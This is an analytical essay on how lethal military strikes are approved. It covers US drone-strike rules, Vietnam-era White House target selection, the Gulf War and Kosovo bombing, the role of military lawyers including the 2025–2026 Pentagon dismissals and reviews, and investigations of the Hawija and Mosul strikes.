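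The number of approved people is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. The Pentagon study counted 16 authorised targets in Yemen at the end of June 2012. Over 2011 and 2012, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded at least 54 US strikes and other attacks there that killed at least 293 people, 55 of them civilians. Attacks could outnumber approved targets without anyone ignoring the procedure, because the CIA reportedly had its own list, officials said that Obama had approved some strikes on unidentified people, and one target could take several attempts. In April 2012, for example, an attack on a man the military called Objective Rhodes missed him and killed two others.

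### An assigned decision with a test attached

The presidential rules specify who decides and limit what most of those people may approve. Suppose that in 2014 every principal agrees that a man in a Yemeni village qualifies as a target, and the agency head approves him. A drone then finds him in a house, and analysts think there is a one-in-five chance that a child is inside. Under the 2013 guidance, the agency head could not rely on the earlier approval to order the strike, however valuable the man was, even though the law of proportionality might have allowed it.

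A government can therefore assign a decision to someone and specify the answer in the same document. For civilian harm, the White House did this with the near-certainty test, which asks officers only the factual question of how sure anyone is that no civilian will be hurt, instead of having them weigh expected deaths against military advantage, as proportionality requires. In PBS's *U.S. discloses conditions for lethal drone strikes* (2016), a White House spokesman said the standards offered protections beyond those the law requires, which was true on paper.

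Applying the near-certainty test still takes judgment. In 2013 the White House told agencies to agree on their own procedures for assessing near certainty, and gave no percentage. The result also depends on who counts as a civilian. The 2013 definition of "non-combatant" excluded anyone who was taking a direct part in hostilities or was targetable as part of a warring party, so a strike could appear to pass if officials mistook a bystander for someone in either group. Officials can also be wrong even when they are nearly certain. In January 2015 a CIA strike in Pakistan killed two hostages held by al-Qaeda, an American and an Italian. The White House said afterwards that officials had been nearly certain the hostages were not there.

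The Pentagon study described a different test for the earlier strikes. That test required near certainty that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing to contradict them. For civilians, it required only a "low CDE" (collateral damage estimate), which is not the same as near certainty that nobody will be hurt. The study may reflect the rules before May 2013, but a National Security Council spokesperson would not explain the difference.

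None of the three texts bound the president as they bound everyone else. The 2013 guidance preserved his power to consider any lawful proposal outside its terms, the 2017 principles preserved his right to authorise action inconsistent with them, and the 2022 memorandum allowed variances. An agency head whose proposed strike failed the near-certainty test therefore had to call it off or ask the president for an exception. Asking for an exception moved the decision up a level, much as the casualty cut-off did. When the government released the 2013 text in 2016, the ACLU, whose lawsuit had prompted the release, asked whether the president had waived the requirements in particular cases. The answer matters because frequent waivers would make the test a rule for referring strikes to the president rather than a near-prohibition on them.

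Critics also disliked the mixture of standards and procedure. *Drone Rule Book Working Thread* (2016), on the national security blog emptywheel, argued that this mixture made the guidance far less valuable than it claimed to be. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) complained that the text detailed procedure but gave no new insight into what intelligence was needed to kill someone. The second complaint is largely right about the published version, which specifies which officials had to be nearly certain but not what evidence would have been enough.

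## Political leaders who approved individual targets, from Vietnam to Kosovo

Under the present American process, only exceptional strikes need approval from Washington. During Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to October 1968, fixed targets, even ordinary road bridges, normally needed White House approval. President Lyndon Johnson usually decided on these requests over lunch with a few advisers.

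### How a target reached the Tuesday lunch

In *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, Parks (1982), a US Army lawyer and severe critic of the campaign, described how proposed targets reached the White House. The navy's carrier force and the Seventh Air Force nominated targets, and the Pacific commander, Admiral Sharp, reviewed them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then weighed each target's military value and political risk and sent a ranked list to Defence Secretary Robert McNamara. His civilian staff revised the list, the State Department checked it against current peace initiatives, and the secretaries of defence and state discussed it before it went to the White House.

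The Joint Chiefs often left out targets they expected Johnson to reject, so their lists were an incomplete record of what they wanted to strike. McNamara told the Senate in 1967 that Phuc Yen, North Vietnam's main military jet base, had at times been missing from the recommended list. According to Parks, the Joint Chiefs had dropped it from some weekly lists because the White House kept refusing to approve it.

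McNamara's staff also changed the estimates of civilian deaths before Johnson saw them. The Joint Chiefs estimated deaths among civilians near a target, and the staff added the civilians working inside it. Parks considered this a legal mistake because he thought workers in a military target accepted the danger as part of the job, but lawyers still argue about that.

For the lunch, officials reduced each target to a single sheet with four headings: the military advantage, the risk to aircraft and pilots, the estimated civilian casualties and the danger to people from third countries. Parks wrote that each guest graded the target under these headings and someone averaged the grades. Johnson looked at the averages and then made his own choice. He also set conditions, which could include the number of aircraft, the date, the route, the weapons and whether pilots could return for a second attack.

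The grading may have been less regular than this suggests. Califano (1965), in *Memorandum for the Record*, summarised a lunch on 13 September 1965 without mentioning grades, and the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, the State Department's published record of the lunch on 26 September 1967, contains none. On both occasions the advisers simply argued, and some of the arguing took place beforehand. McGeorge Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Johnson before the 1965 lunch that McNamara had already accepted Secretary of State Dean Rusk's advice not to extend the bombing north-east of Hanoi.

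About 160 Tuesday lunches took place between 1964 and 1968, according to *Air Power and Limited War* (Clodfelter, 1987), which draws on a study by David Humphrey of the Johnson Library. In May 1967 Benjamin Read, a senior State Department official, described the lunches to journalists, whose notes are in the National Security Archive's *The Tuesday Lunch* (1967). The regular guests were Rusk, McNamara, the national security adviser Walt Rostow and the press secretary. They usually had about two hours to discuss a dozen subjects, only one of which was Vietnam. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did not attend regularly until late 1967, so McNamara presented the military's case for most of the campaign, though he often disagreed with it.

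Read said that nobody took notes. According to the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), Johnson's deputy press secretary began taking notes regularly in July 1967, and his notes cover about 45 lunches. Historians of the earlier lunches rely heavily on scattered memoranda and people's memories.

The lunch guests sometimes disagreed about what Johnson had decided. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, used to call his counterpart at the Pentagon afterward to compare versions. The confusion also affected pilots. In May 1965 a wing commander in Thailand asked his headquarters how many vehicles made a convoy and whether he could attack a single truck. While he waited for an answer, he defined a convoy as three vehicles within a mile.

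A worse case began in late 1966, when Washington asked why the Seventh Air Force had not attacked a missile fuel store near Hanoi. William Greenhalgh, an intelligence officer there, told Clodfelter twenty years later that his staff had checked the coordinates and found a small village with one long storage building and no road, railway or waterway leading to it. He took the problem to the commander of Pacific Air Forces, who told him to bomb the site. The pilots couldn't tell which village was meant, so they guessed and bombed the wrong one. Greenhalgh's staff then showed them the right one on photographs, and the next mission destroyed it but revealed no sign of anything military.

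### What Johnson refused, and why

The Joint Chiefs had drawn up a list of 94 fixed targets in 1964, before the campaign began. The Pentagon's chief lawyer approved the list as lawful, but Johnson and McNamara rejected it as a programme and released targets from it gradually. Pilots also needed White House approval to attack anything within 30 miles of Hanoi or 10 miles of Haiphong, the main port. Approval was even rarer in the smaller prohibited zones inside those areas. Another zone ran along the Chinese border.

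Parks wrote that limiting civilian casualties became the main test for approving a target. The records of individual decisions are more mixed. In September 1965 the Joint Chiefs asked to bomb missile sites and bomber airfields near Hanoi, Haiphong and China. McNamara called this a significant escalation, and Johnson put it off. Rusk was worried about two bridges on the route to China, so Johnson allowed attacks on each for only one day, and Califano recorded no discussion of civilians.

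Johnson and McNamara discussed a strike on the Phuc Yen airfield at the lunch of 26 September 1967. Henry Kissinger, then a private go-between, was trying to open talks with Hanoi through contacts in Paris. McNamara opposed heavier bombing in general while this effort continued, but saw little risk of a Soviet reaction to a strike on the airfield. Johnson thought the North Vietnamese were "playing us for suckers" and authorised the attack that day. He withdrew permission within three days and gave it again on 24 October. The notes record a long argument about negotiation and public support at home, but no discussion of how many civilians the attack might kill.

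Civilian casualties mattered more in the decision to bomb North Vietnam's oil stores. In March 1966 McNamara recommended strikes on seven of them, leaving out two airfield depots because he expected heavy civilian casualties there. Johnson waited first for political unrest in South Vietnam to subside and then for several peace initiatives to end. At a meeting on 22 June he asked Wheeler whether mining Haiphong harbour might bring in China or the Soviet Union. Wheeler said it would not, and Johnson asked if he was more sure than General MacArthur had been before China intervened in Korea in 1950.

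Bad weather and a press leak caused further delays. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Johnson was still worried about his own travel plans and about hitting a Soviet tanker when McNamara telephoned on 28 June. The attacks began the next day. Johnson had required experienced pilots, good visibility and a single line of approach that avoided populated areas. A foreign observer in Hanoi, quoted in the CIA's *Revised Text for Pages 6* (2001), reported very light civilian casualties. This is only one person's account, but Johnson's conditions could plausibly have saved lives.

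Johnson's care for civilians was partly strategic. Clodfelter explained the precautions as an attempt to avoid upsetting world opinion or provoking Moscow and Beijing. A president with this motive may protect civilians less well where diplomats and reporters are unlikely to notice.

Of 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, Parks counted only about 1,000 against the 22 fixed targets that the White House had authorised. On most of the others, pilots searched the roads and railways for trucks and trains. Johnson limited the areas and the number of flights, but he didn't examine what each pilot attacked. We therefore can't learn much from his choice of individual targets about the danger the other sorties posed to civilians.

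Parks thought the White House had been far stricter than the law required. He read the law as forbidding only casualties on a scale that would shock the world's conscience, judged over a whole campaign. Additional Protocol I of 1977 is harder to read that way, because its proportionality rule refers to "an attack" and it requires planners to take precautions to minimise civilian harm. Some of what Parks put down to Johnson's ignorance of the law looks closer to the later treaty than Parks allowed.

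### Nixon's wider delegation

Richard Nixon controlled the bombing of 1972 more loosely than Johnson had controlled earlier bombing. In Linebacker I, from May to October, he set the broad limits and left commanders much more freedom to choose targets and decide when to attack them. They could attack the guns that North Vietnam had placed on its river dikes, which Johnson had put off limits. Parks wrote that pilots used napalm, cluster bombs and strafing against the gun crews and their equipment to leave the dikes standing.

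Linebacker II, eleven days of heavy raids in December, showed that generals could also control a battle from too far away. Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska planned the B-52 bombers' routes and sent them along similar paths on the first three nights. North Vietnamese missile crews learned what to expect, and the United States lost 15 B-52s during the campaign. By North Vietnam's count, the raids killed more than 1,600 people in Hanoi and Haiphong.

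Clodfelter disagreed with the many air commanders who took the 1972 bombing as proof that fewer political controls would have won the war earlier. The effect of delegation can't be isolated because too much else had changed since Johnson's presidency. Nixon wanted only to withdraw without an immediate communist victory, whereas Johnson had wanted a stable and independent South Vietnam. Nixon had also improved relations with China and the Soviet Union, which removed much of the reason for Johnson's caution. By then North Vietnam was fighting with conventional forces that needed large amounts of supplies, and American aircraft had guided bombs.

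### The Al Firdos bunker

In the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush left most targeting to his commanders. On 13 February, F-117 aircraft bombed a building in Baghdad that American planners knew as the Al Firdos bunker and believed to be a military command post. Civilians were sheltering inside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *30 Years After Desert Storm* puts the death toll at 200 to 400, and Iraqi accounts usually put it slightly above 400. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, February 13, 1991* records that Iraq called the building a residential shelter that day, while the United States insisted that it was a command bunker and suggested that Saddam Hussein had let civilians in to shield it.

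Both bombs hit the intended building. The mistake was about who was inside, and a more accurate weapon would not have helped those people.

Afterwards General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, began personally reviewing proposed targets in Baghdad. Attacks on the centre of the city fell sharply for the rest of the war. Approval had moved up within the military rather than to the president, out of concern about the political damage as well as the deaths. The change probably spared some civilians simply because fewer bombs fell near them.

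It is less clear whether an earlier review would have saved the people in the shelter. A general reading the same intelligence could easily have reached the same conclusion. But the Pentagon acknowledged knowing that the building had been used as a civilian shelter during the Iran–Iraq war, and a senior reviewer could have asked how anyone knew that civilians had stopped using it.

### Nineteen allies over Kosovo

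NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to end its repression of Albanians in Kosovo. The alliance then had 19 members and acted by consensus. The members' ambassadors, meeting as the North Atlantic Council, authorised broad phases of the campaign rather than individual targets, and left further decisions to Secretary-General Javier Solana.

Individual targets went through national channels instead. General Wesley Clark, the American officer who commanded NATO's forces, sent the more sensitive proposals to the Pentagon, and some went on to President Bill Clinton. The British and French governments reviewed many of the same targets. A government could also refuse to let its aircraft take part. Britain insisted on checking targets for American bombers that flew from British bases.

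In September 1999 Dana Priest of the Washington Post reported that Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, had wanted to review targets where a strike might cause high casualties or affect large numbers of civilians, such as the power grid and buildings in central Belgrade. She reported that President Jacques Chirac of France also wanted to review targets in Montenegro, the smaller Yugoslav republic, whose government opposed the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević. The criteria therefore included wider hardship and politics as well as expected deaths. A bridge or a power station could go to a head of government for review even if an attack at night would probably kill nobody.

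Chirac later took public credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. NATO spared them because destroying them would have disrupted civilians' daily lives and because many Europeans already disliked the bombing of the capital.

Some objections only delayed an attack. Human Rights Watch reported that NATO first planned to bomb the headquarters of Serbian state television on 12 April, but postponed the strike because France disapproved. The allies disagreed partly over whether a broadcaster was a lawful target. NATO bombed the building on 23 April and killed 16 people who worked there.

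Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told the Senate that October that he would have struck hard at the leadership in Belgrade on the first night. He thought gradual bombing had given Milošević time to adapt. The allies had not agreed to such a campaign, and several of their governments faced strong opposition at home. Short's plan might have ended the war sooner or split the alliance before the bombing succeeded.

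### The Chinese embassy

On the night of 7 May 1999 an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured about twenty others. The United States had meant to hit the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away.

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a House committee in July. His agency had nominated the target, the only one it proposed in the campaign. An officer had the correct street address but no coordinates. He took the positions of known addresses on nearby parallel streets and estimated where the same number would fall on the directorate's street, but the location he arrived at was the embassy. Soldiers use a similar technique to work out positions in open country, but it is unreliable for buildings because numbers on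 neighbouring streets may not line up.

The officer's maps did not show the embassy there. It had moved from another part of Belgrade in 1996, and the databases of protected sites still had the old address. Some American officials knew the new address because they had visited the embassy, but nobody asked them.

The proposal then passed the military reviews and received approval at the top of the American chain. Reviewers compared the coordinates with the databases and found no embassy nearby. They could also assess the building's construction and the likely harm to its neighbours, but these checks all relied on the assumption that it was the directorate. Approval by a more senior person added no information about the address, because that person's papers used the same location.

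One intelligence officer had reason to think that the directorate was in a different building nearby, and he telephoned officers in Europe about his doubts, including on the day of the attack. Nobody stopped the mission, and the officer, who was fairly junior, had no authority to withdraw a target that his superiors had approved.

Clinton apologised, and the United States later paid 4.5 million dollars to the victims and their families and 28 million for the embassy. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others in 2000. China rejected the explanation. In October 1999 the Observer in London and the Danish newspaper Politiken quoted unnamed officials who said the attack had been deliberate, which the American and British governments denied. Tenet headed the agency at fault, but his account is detailed and fits the records of the embassy's move. The public evidence for a deliberate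 attack is much weaker.

NATO largely avoided central Belgrade for about two weeks afterwards. As in Baghdad, leaders responded to a mistake about a building by bombing the capital less. This reduces the risk of another such mistake but doesn't correct the maps.

### Did political control cost too much?

Parks gives the best evidence that it did. At first the White House did not let pilots attack the new Soviet-made missile sites in North Vietnam, and by the end of 1965 there were more than sixty around Hanoi and Haiphong. To avoid the missiles, pilots flew in at 12,000 to 15,000 feet instead of 25,000 to 30,000, which brought them within range of anti-aircraft guns. North Vietnam also noticed that the Americans avoided populated places, a rule meant to protect civilians, so it put missiles, guns and supplies there, which endangered the people living in them.

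Commanders free to choose their own targets might still have lost. An official study published by the Defense Department records that the Air Force wanted fewer restraints, especially around Hanoi and Haiphong. The 1966 attacks on North Vietnam's oil partly tested the idea that fewer restraints would make the bombing more effective, and the results were poor. The first raids destroyed most of the Haiphong depot and all of the one at Hanoi. Two months later, a group of scientists advising the government estimated that the trucks carrying supplies south needed only about five per cent of North Vietnam's oil. Earlier strikes might have done more damage, because the delay had given North Vietnam time to disperse its stocks, but the guerrilla war in the South did not need much fuel. Clodfelter also blamed six months of bad flying weather each year and poor management by the military.

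The contrary claim, that Johnson's restraint kept China and the Soviet Union out, is harder to test. Neither country entered the war as China had in Korea, which was the outcome Johnson wanted. Parks thought there had been no serious danger of a wider war after 1965 and suspected that Johnson cared more about his domestic programmes. But Parks wrote with hindsight, and Johnson had to rely on advisers who could not know how Beijing would respond. Nixon's heavier bombing in 1972 brought no intervention either, although he had already visited Beijing by then.

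Kosovo is better evidence for keeping political control, because the campaign depended on allied consent. NATO needed allied bases, airspace and votes, and it still had them when Milošević gave way in June. However, nobody can show that a particular veto kept a particular ally in the campaign. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in the bombing, and a veto meant to hold the alliance together could have lowered or raised that number. Sparing a bridge protects the people on it, but civilians elsewhere may be killed if the war lasts another week as a result.

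## What military lawyers do in strike approval

An American commander normally has a military lawyer, called a judge advocate, to consult about a strike, but the commander makes the decision. In *Almost divine power*, the political geographer Craig Jones (2021) describes the lawyer's job as interpreting the rules of war, weighing the legal risk of a proposed action and giving advice, preferably brief.

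### Reviewing a planned strike

In the post office example, the lawyer first sees the target as a file. Under the procedure the Joint Staff described in 2009, staff checked whether a nominated target was fully developed and whether the intelligence supported it, then put it through a combined "Effects and Legal Review". The question printed beside that stage was whether an attack would further the commander's objectives, which is not a legal question. Reviewing effects and law together still makes some sense, because judging whether harm to the neighbours is excessive requires knowing what the attack would gain.

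The lawyer would probably ask when anyone last saw the brigade's staff enter the building, whether postal workers still use it, and whether this commander may accept the predicted harm. The timing and method of the attack also matter. In *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024), an interview about his research, Jones says planners ask, for example, whether to warn civilians and whether to wait for night, when schools are empty. Waiting for night would be a mistake here, because the people in the apartment block would be at home asleep. A lawyer who points this out can reduce the danger to civilians without objecting to the strike.

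An investigator can later check the legal information in a planned target's folder, but a spoken exchange during a dynamic strike leaves no comparable record unless someone writes it down.

### Advice at short notice

If a drone crew spots the brigade's staff moving into the garage, the lawyer may have only minutes to respond. Military lawyers told Jones they had to make split-second decisions weighing military factors against people's lives. Commanders want quick answers. David Deptula (2023), in *Remarks for National Security Law Conference*, told an audience at Duke University that he was "obsessed with closing kill chains as quickly as possible" within moral, ethical and legal bounds. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

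Lawyers can review a strike quickly partly because they do some of the work beforehand. They advise on the rules of engagement, so the lawyer on duty can often check whether a strike fits rules that colleagues have already examined. This speeds up the legal analysis, but the lawyer still depends on others for the facts, such as who is in the garage.

Some military lawyers advise on strikes routinely. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, Jones reports that one lawyer said he had given legal input on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone. Without a count of the strikes he opposed or changed, that figure is limited evidence of his influence.

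### Advice is not a veto

An American military lawyer can object to a strike but cannot formally block it. In the Joint Staff's 2009 flowchart for handling strike requests, staff brief the commander, who approves or disapproves, and no step requires a lawyer's consent. An objection also does not automatically move the decision to a higher level, whereas a casualty estimate above the cut-off value once did. The lawyer can still raise the matter with the lawyer at the next higher headquarters, and a worried commander can ask a superior to decide.

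A military lawyer's objection can stop a strike even without a formal veto. By Gersten's account, Mullah Omar was able to drive away in 2001 because a lawyer had doubts about striking him. A commander who ignores advice that a strike is unlawful also takes a personal risk, because it is harder to claim later that nobody saw the problem.

Israel appears to give lawyers a more formal role in planned strikes. During its three-week offensive in Gaza in 2008 and 2009, the military publicised its lawyers' involvement. Levin and Jones record that lawyers signed off on at least every pre-planned strike. This suggests that a strike needed a lawyer's agreement, but does not show whether a commander could overrule a refusal. Lawyers also advised senior officers on the overall shape of the operation, which could influence many strikes at once.

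### How lawyers entered the operations room

In the Second World War, American military lawyers had little to do with choosing targets. Colonel Howard Brundage, an army lawyer quoted in the Lieber Institute article, recalled that they were "far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger".

Levin and Jones trace the change to the Vietnam War, especially the US military's failure to stop its soldiers from committing war crimes. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered several hundred unarmed villagers. The reforms that followed made law a regular part of military training and planning.

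Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to military commanders at the appropriate level. The advisers' role is to advise on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on how to teach both to the troops. The article does not give them the power to stop an attack, and it lets each state decide which level is appropriate. The United States is not a party to the Protocol and built its own system.

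Many American commanders came home from Vietnam believing that they had lost the war because lawyers and politicians restricted targets. Jones thinks they misread the history, but military lawyers had to work with them. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the lawyers began to call their field "operational law", partly to distance it from international law, which commanders associated with restrictions. They taught commanders what the law permitted as well as what it prohibited.

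Lawyers accompanied US forces into Panama in 1989 and helped plan the 1991 Gulf War. Bombing in that war wrecked much of Iraq's essential infrastructure, which some scholars found hard to reconcile with the idea that law had restrained the campaign. Their doubts were an early version of the present argument about military lawyers.

### Do lawyers restrain strikes or make them easier?

Former military lawyers usually say that they help both to protect civilians and to achieve the commander's aims, and see no conflict between the two. Richard Harding, the US Air Force's top lawyer from 2010 to 2014, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* that judge advocates help to minimise civilian harm. Don Christensen, a former chief prosecutor for the air force, described the job as finding lawful ways to achieve what the commander wants.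 For a strike on a post office, for example, a lawyer might suggest a smaller bomb so that the strike could go ahead with less danger to people nearby.

Jones is more critical. His book *The War Lawyers* (2020), as summarised in ISRF's *New Book* (2021), argues that lawyers constrain military violence but also enable and legitimise it, and sometimes extend it. A review in Society and Space's *The War Lawyers* says that the required legal and moral checks "grease the gears rather than gum up the works". On this view, legal clearance helps people go ahead with a killing that might otherwise have troubled them.

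The book is based on several years of fieldwork and more than 50 interviews with American and Israeli military lawyers, according to the podcast Law and the Future of War. Interviews on this scale are good evidence of how lawyers understand their work, but they cannot establish how many strikes lawyers prevented or how many would have been worse without them. To find that out, a researcher would need the original proposals, including those that staff dropped after talking informally with a lawyer.

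Jones's best example of lawyers extending violence concerns the rules for a whole conflict. Daniel Reisner, who once headed the Israeli military's international law branch, argued at the start of the second Palestinian uprising in 2000 that Israel should treat its relationship with the Palestinians as a war. He told Jones he made up the term "armed conflict short of war" one evening because he needed a name for what he saw as a new legal reality.

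The label mattered because human rights law allows killing only in exceptional circumstances and as a last resort, while the law of war accepts it as a normal part of fighting, within limits such as proportionality. A lawyer correctly applying the law of war could therefore approve an attack that would be illegal in policing. Reisner's argument came before the lawyers' advice on individual strikes, so a study of that advice alone would miss this effect. This is also only Reisner's account of his own influence.

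Other critics think lawyers restrain too much. David French, a former army lawyer, wrote in 2015 that the rules then in force had effectively moved combat decisions from experienced soldiers to far less experienced lawyers. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy head of the air force's lawyers, pointed out that military and civilian leaders decide the rules of engagement, and that the defence secretary and ultimately the president are responsible for them. This is a good answer on formal authority, but French's complaint was about practice, and a young officer may not feel free to reject a lawyer's advice even with the formal authority to do so.

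French and Jones disagree about whether lawyers make strikes too hard or too easy, but both worry that legal advice replaces the commander's own judgment. A commander can avoid deciding whether to strike by treating "lawful" as an order to proceed, or by treating any legal doubt as a reason to stop.

Military lawyers have also argued among themselves about unnecessary restrictions. Charles Pede, then the army's top lawyer, warned in 2021 that nearly 20 years of restrictive counterterrorism rules had shaped a generation of commanders and lawyers and opened a gap between policy and what the law of war requires. *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh 2025) examines an effort by some US military lawyers to define how the law would apply in a large war against an opponent such as China. Some of the pressure to drop restrictions that the law does not require therefore came from lawyers, and it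 began before the present administration.

### The dismissals of February 2025

On 21 February 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Joseph Berger and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer, the top lawyers of the army and the air force. The navy's top lawyer had retired a few weeks earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, though many reports put the number of dismissals at three.

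Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and were not "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". He also wanted to open up the selection of their successors and suggested that military lawyers had been choosing one another. Harding replied that officers from outside the legal corps made up more than 90 per cent of a typical selection board.

Dunlap accepted that an administration may choose leaders who will carry out its policies, provided the policies are legal. Steven Lepper, another retired air force lawyer, worried that lower-level commanders might stop following legal advice if they thought it could damage their careers. Despite his earlier criticism, French wrote that dismissing lawyers would not change the rules but could make the advice worse.

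Hegseth also planned to reduce the top posts from three stars to two. Congress had raised their rank after the detainee abuse scandals of the Iraq and Afghan wars, when lawyers' warnings had not reached the highest levels of government. Harding feared that two-star lawyers would be left out of important meetings.

In December 2025 congressional negotiators included a provision in the annual defence bill that would require the defence secretary to give Congress a reason within five days of removing a service's top lawyer early, as Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) reported. One former military lawyer doubted that this would make much difference, because the Pentagon could offer a stock phrase such as "loss of trust and confidence".

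### The reviews of 2026

In March 2026 Hegseth ordered what he called a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the military's legal offices. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), gave the services 45 days to report and six months to make any changes. (The Department of War is the administration's new name for the Defense Department.) He wanted uniformed lawyers to concentrate on military operations and recommended that civilian lawyers handle matters such as contracts and property.

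On paper, this does not change legal advice on strikes. Hegseth kept judge advocates responsible for the law of armed conflict and required that any changes preserve their legal independence. He also softened the earlier plan by allowing service secretaries to recommend their service's top lawyer for three-star rank.

Some reports nevertheless described the review as a staff cut. The Greek news site Zougla, relaying a Politico report, wrote that Hegseth would further reduce the number of lawyers advising commanders. In Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026), Sean Timmons claimed that the intention was to "thin out the ranks considerably". The memorandum contains no target for staff cuts. Defense One's *Hegseth orders 'ruthless' review of JAGs* (2026) gives figures obtained before the review. Uniformed legal staff had increased slightly over the previous year,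 to 1,236 in the air force and about 1,030 in the navy. Civilian legal staff had shrunk in both services, from about 700 to 550 in the navy. The army gave no figures.

Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who teaches law at the University of Mississippi, agreed with Hegseth that military lawyers sometimes do work better suited to civilians. He hoped the Pentagon would keep up the number of military lawyers and place them closer to commanders. Lepper called the message hypocritical because the administration had approved more than 600 military lawyers for temporary duty as immigration judges and sent dozens more to work as federal prosecutors. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, June 2026) describes a Senate measure that would require an investigation into these assignments.

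In May, Hegseth ordered a further review, this time of the whole military legal system, by a panel that reports to him. Lepper told Military Times, in *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026), that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers were delaying battlefield decisions. Evidence of harm from the dismissals is also limited. Lepper and other former military lawyers have said that proper legal safeguards would have prevented many of the administration's actions, including strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean. Testing that claim would require knowing what legal advice commanders received and whether they followed it, but that advice is usually confidential.

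### What a lawyer can say about "excessive"

In legal review, a lawyer partly applies written rules, for example by checking whether a building is on the no-strike list or whether a colonel has authority to approve the attack. The lawyer has much less to look up on proportionality, and the Joint Staff assigned that analysis to commanders in 2009.

A lawyer could reasonably advise that an attack on the post office was unlawful if it would probably kill a dozen residents and interrupt the brigade's messages for ten minutes, but lawful if it would probably injure one resident and stop a major assault. In cases between these, the lawyer may only be able to say that a reasonable commander could decide either way. The commander probably knows more than the lawyer about the military value of interrupting the brigade's messages, but neither has an agreed way of comparing that value with the residents'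 lives.

Someone might still be able to write a more exact rule. Civilian lawyers also give case-by-case advice on words such as "reasonable", and court decisions make those words easier to apply over time. Courts rarely rule on individual airstrikes, so they have done less to clarify "excessive". The lawyer who advised on more than 1,000 operations may have followed a consistent pattern that someone could turn into guidance, or may have treated similar cases differently without noticing.

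Even an exact legal rule would leave the commander with a decision, because the law limits attacks but does not require commanders to carry out every lawful one. For example, a lawyer might advise that it is lawful to bomb a post office that a brigade is using as its headquarters. The commander could accept that advice and still wait a day, in case the brigade moves its headquarters away from a nearby apartment block.

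## What investigations show about approval and error

Approvers and the lawyers who advise them depend on facts that other people have gathered. Inquiries into five strikes between 2015 and 2026 show how those facts can be wrong or missing, and whether a more senior approver would have had better information.

### Explosives at the target

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija where Islamic State made car bombs. The explosives inside went off and destroyed part of the surrounding residential area. The Dutch government reports at least 70 civilian casualties. The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which interviewed 119 victims with its partners, counts at least 85 deaths.

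The Hawija strike needed approval from both the US-led coalition and a Dutch officer, the "red card holder", who could refuse to let Dutch aircraft take part. *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the Dutch agreed after the Americans advised them that civilian casualties were unlikely at night. But NL Times reports that the Dutch military knew such a large store of explosives could cause many casualties. Both accounts may be right, because an officer could know the explosives were dangerous and still accept an assurance that nobody lived close enough to be hurt.

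A low casualty estimate is a poor guide to the danger of bombing an explosives factory. The 2009 edition of the Joint Chiefs' estimation method excluded secondary explosions, in which material at the target explodes, because analysts could not predict them consistently. The Joint Chiefs only advised commanders to consider the extra risk.

A Dutch commission chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported on the strike in January 2025. According to Just Security's summary, the commission found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own, no means of verifying the American information and no military lawyer present to advise the red card holder. The Dutch approval was therefore a second decision based on the same information. A minister in The Hague would have had the same American assessment, but could have asked how far the blast might reach if the whole store exploded.

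The Dutch were also slow to acknowledge what had happened. Smoke and heat hampered the pilots' first damage assessment, but a flight the next day showed more collateral damage than expected, as the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2016) recorded in an internal memorandum. After watching recovered footage of the strike, Sorgdrager's commission, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, concluded that a truthful after-action report would have led prosecutors to investigate immediately. Such a report would also have warned other approvers about bomb factories.

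Secondary explosions probably also caused most of the deaths in the al-Jadida district of Mosul on 17 March 2017. Iraqi troops asked for an airstrike on two Islamic State snipers in a house. A coalition officer approved a single 500-pound guided bomb, three months after the coalition delegated more of these decisions. He expected it to damage only part of the upper floor and did not know civilians were sheltering below. The house collapsed. Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the US investigation, reported that 101 civilians died inside and four next door. Another 36 people were unaccounted for.

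Isler concluded that Islamic State had put explosives in the house and that the bomb had set them off. Some residents disputed this. He also found that the Iraqi troops had seen no civilians there and that bad weather had kept surveillance aircraft away for the previous two days. A standard casualty estimate would not have shown how many civilians were inside, because it used typical population densities, and more than a hundred people had crowded into this house.

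A general with the same information would not have seen the civilians inside either, but might have guessed they were there. Amnesty International reported that month that the Iraqi authorities had repeatedly told Mosul's residents to stay in their homes. An approver who considered this could have assumed families were inside and asked for a smaller weapon or more surveillance. Either choice might have left Iraqi soldiers under sniper fire for longer.

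### Strikes approved as self-defence

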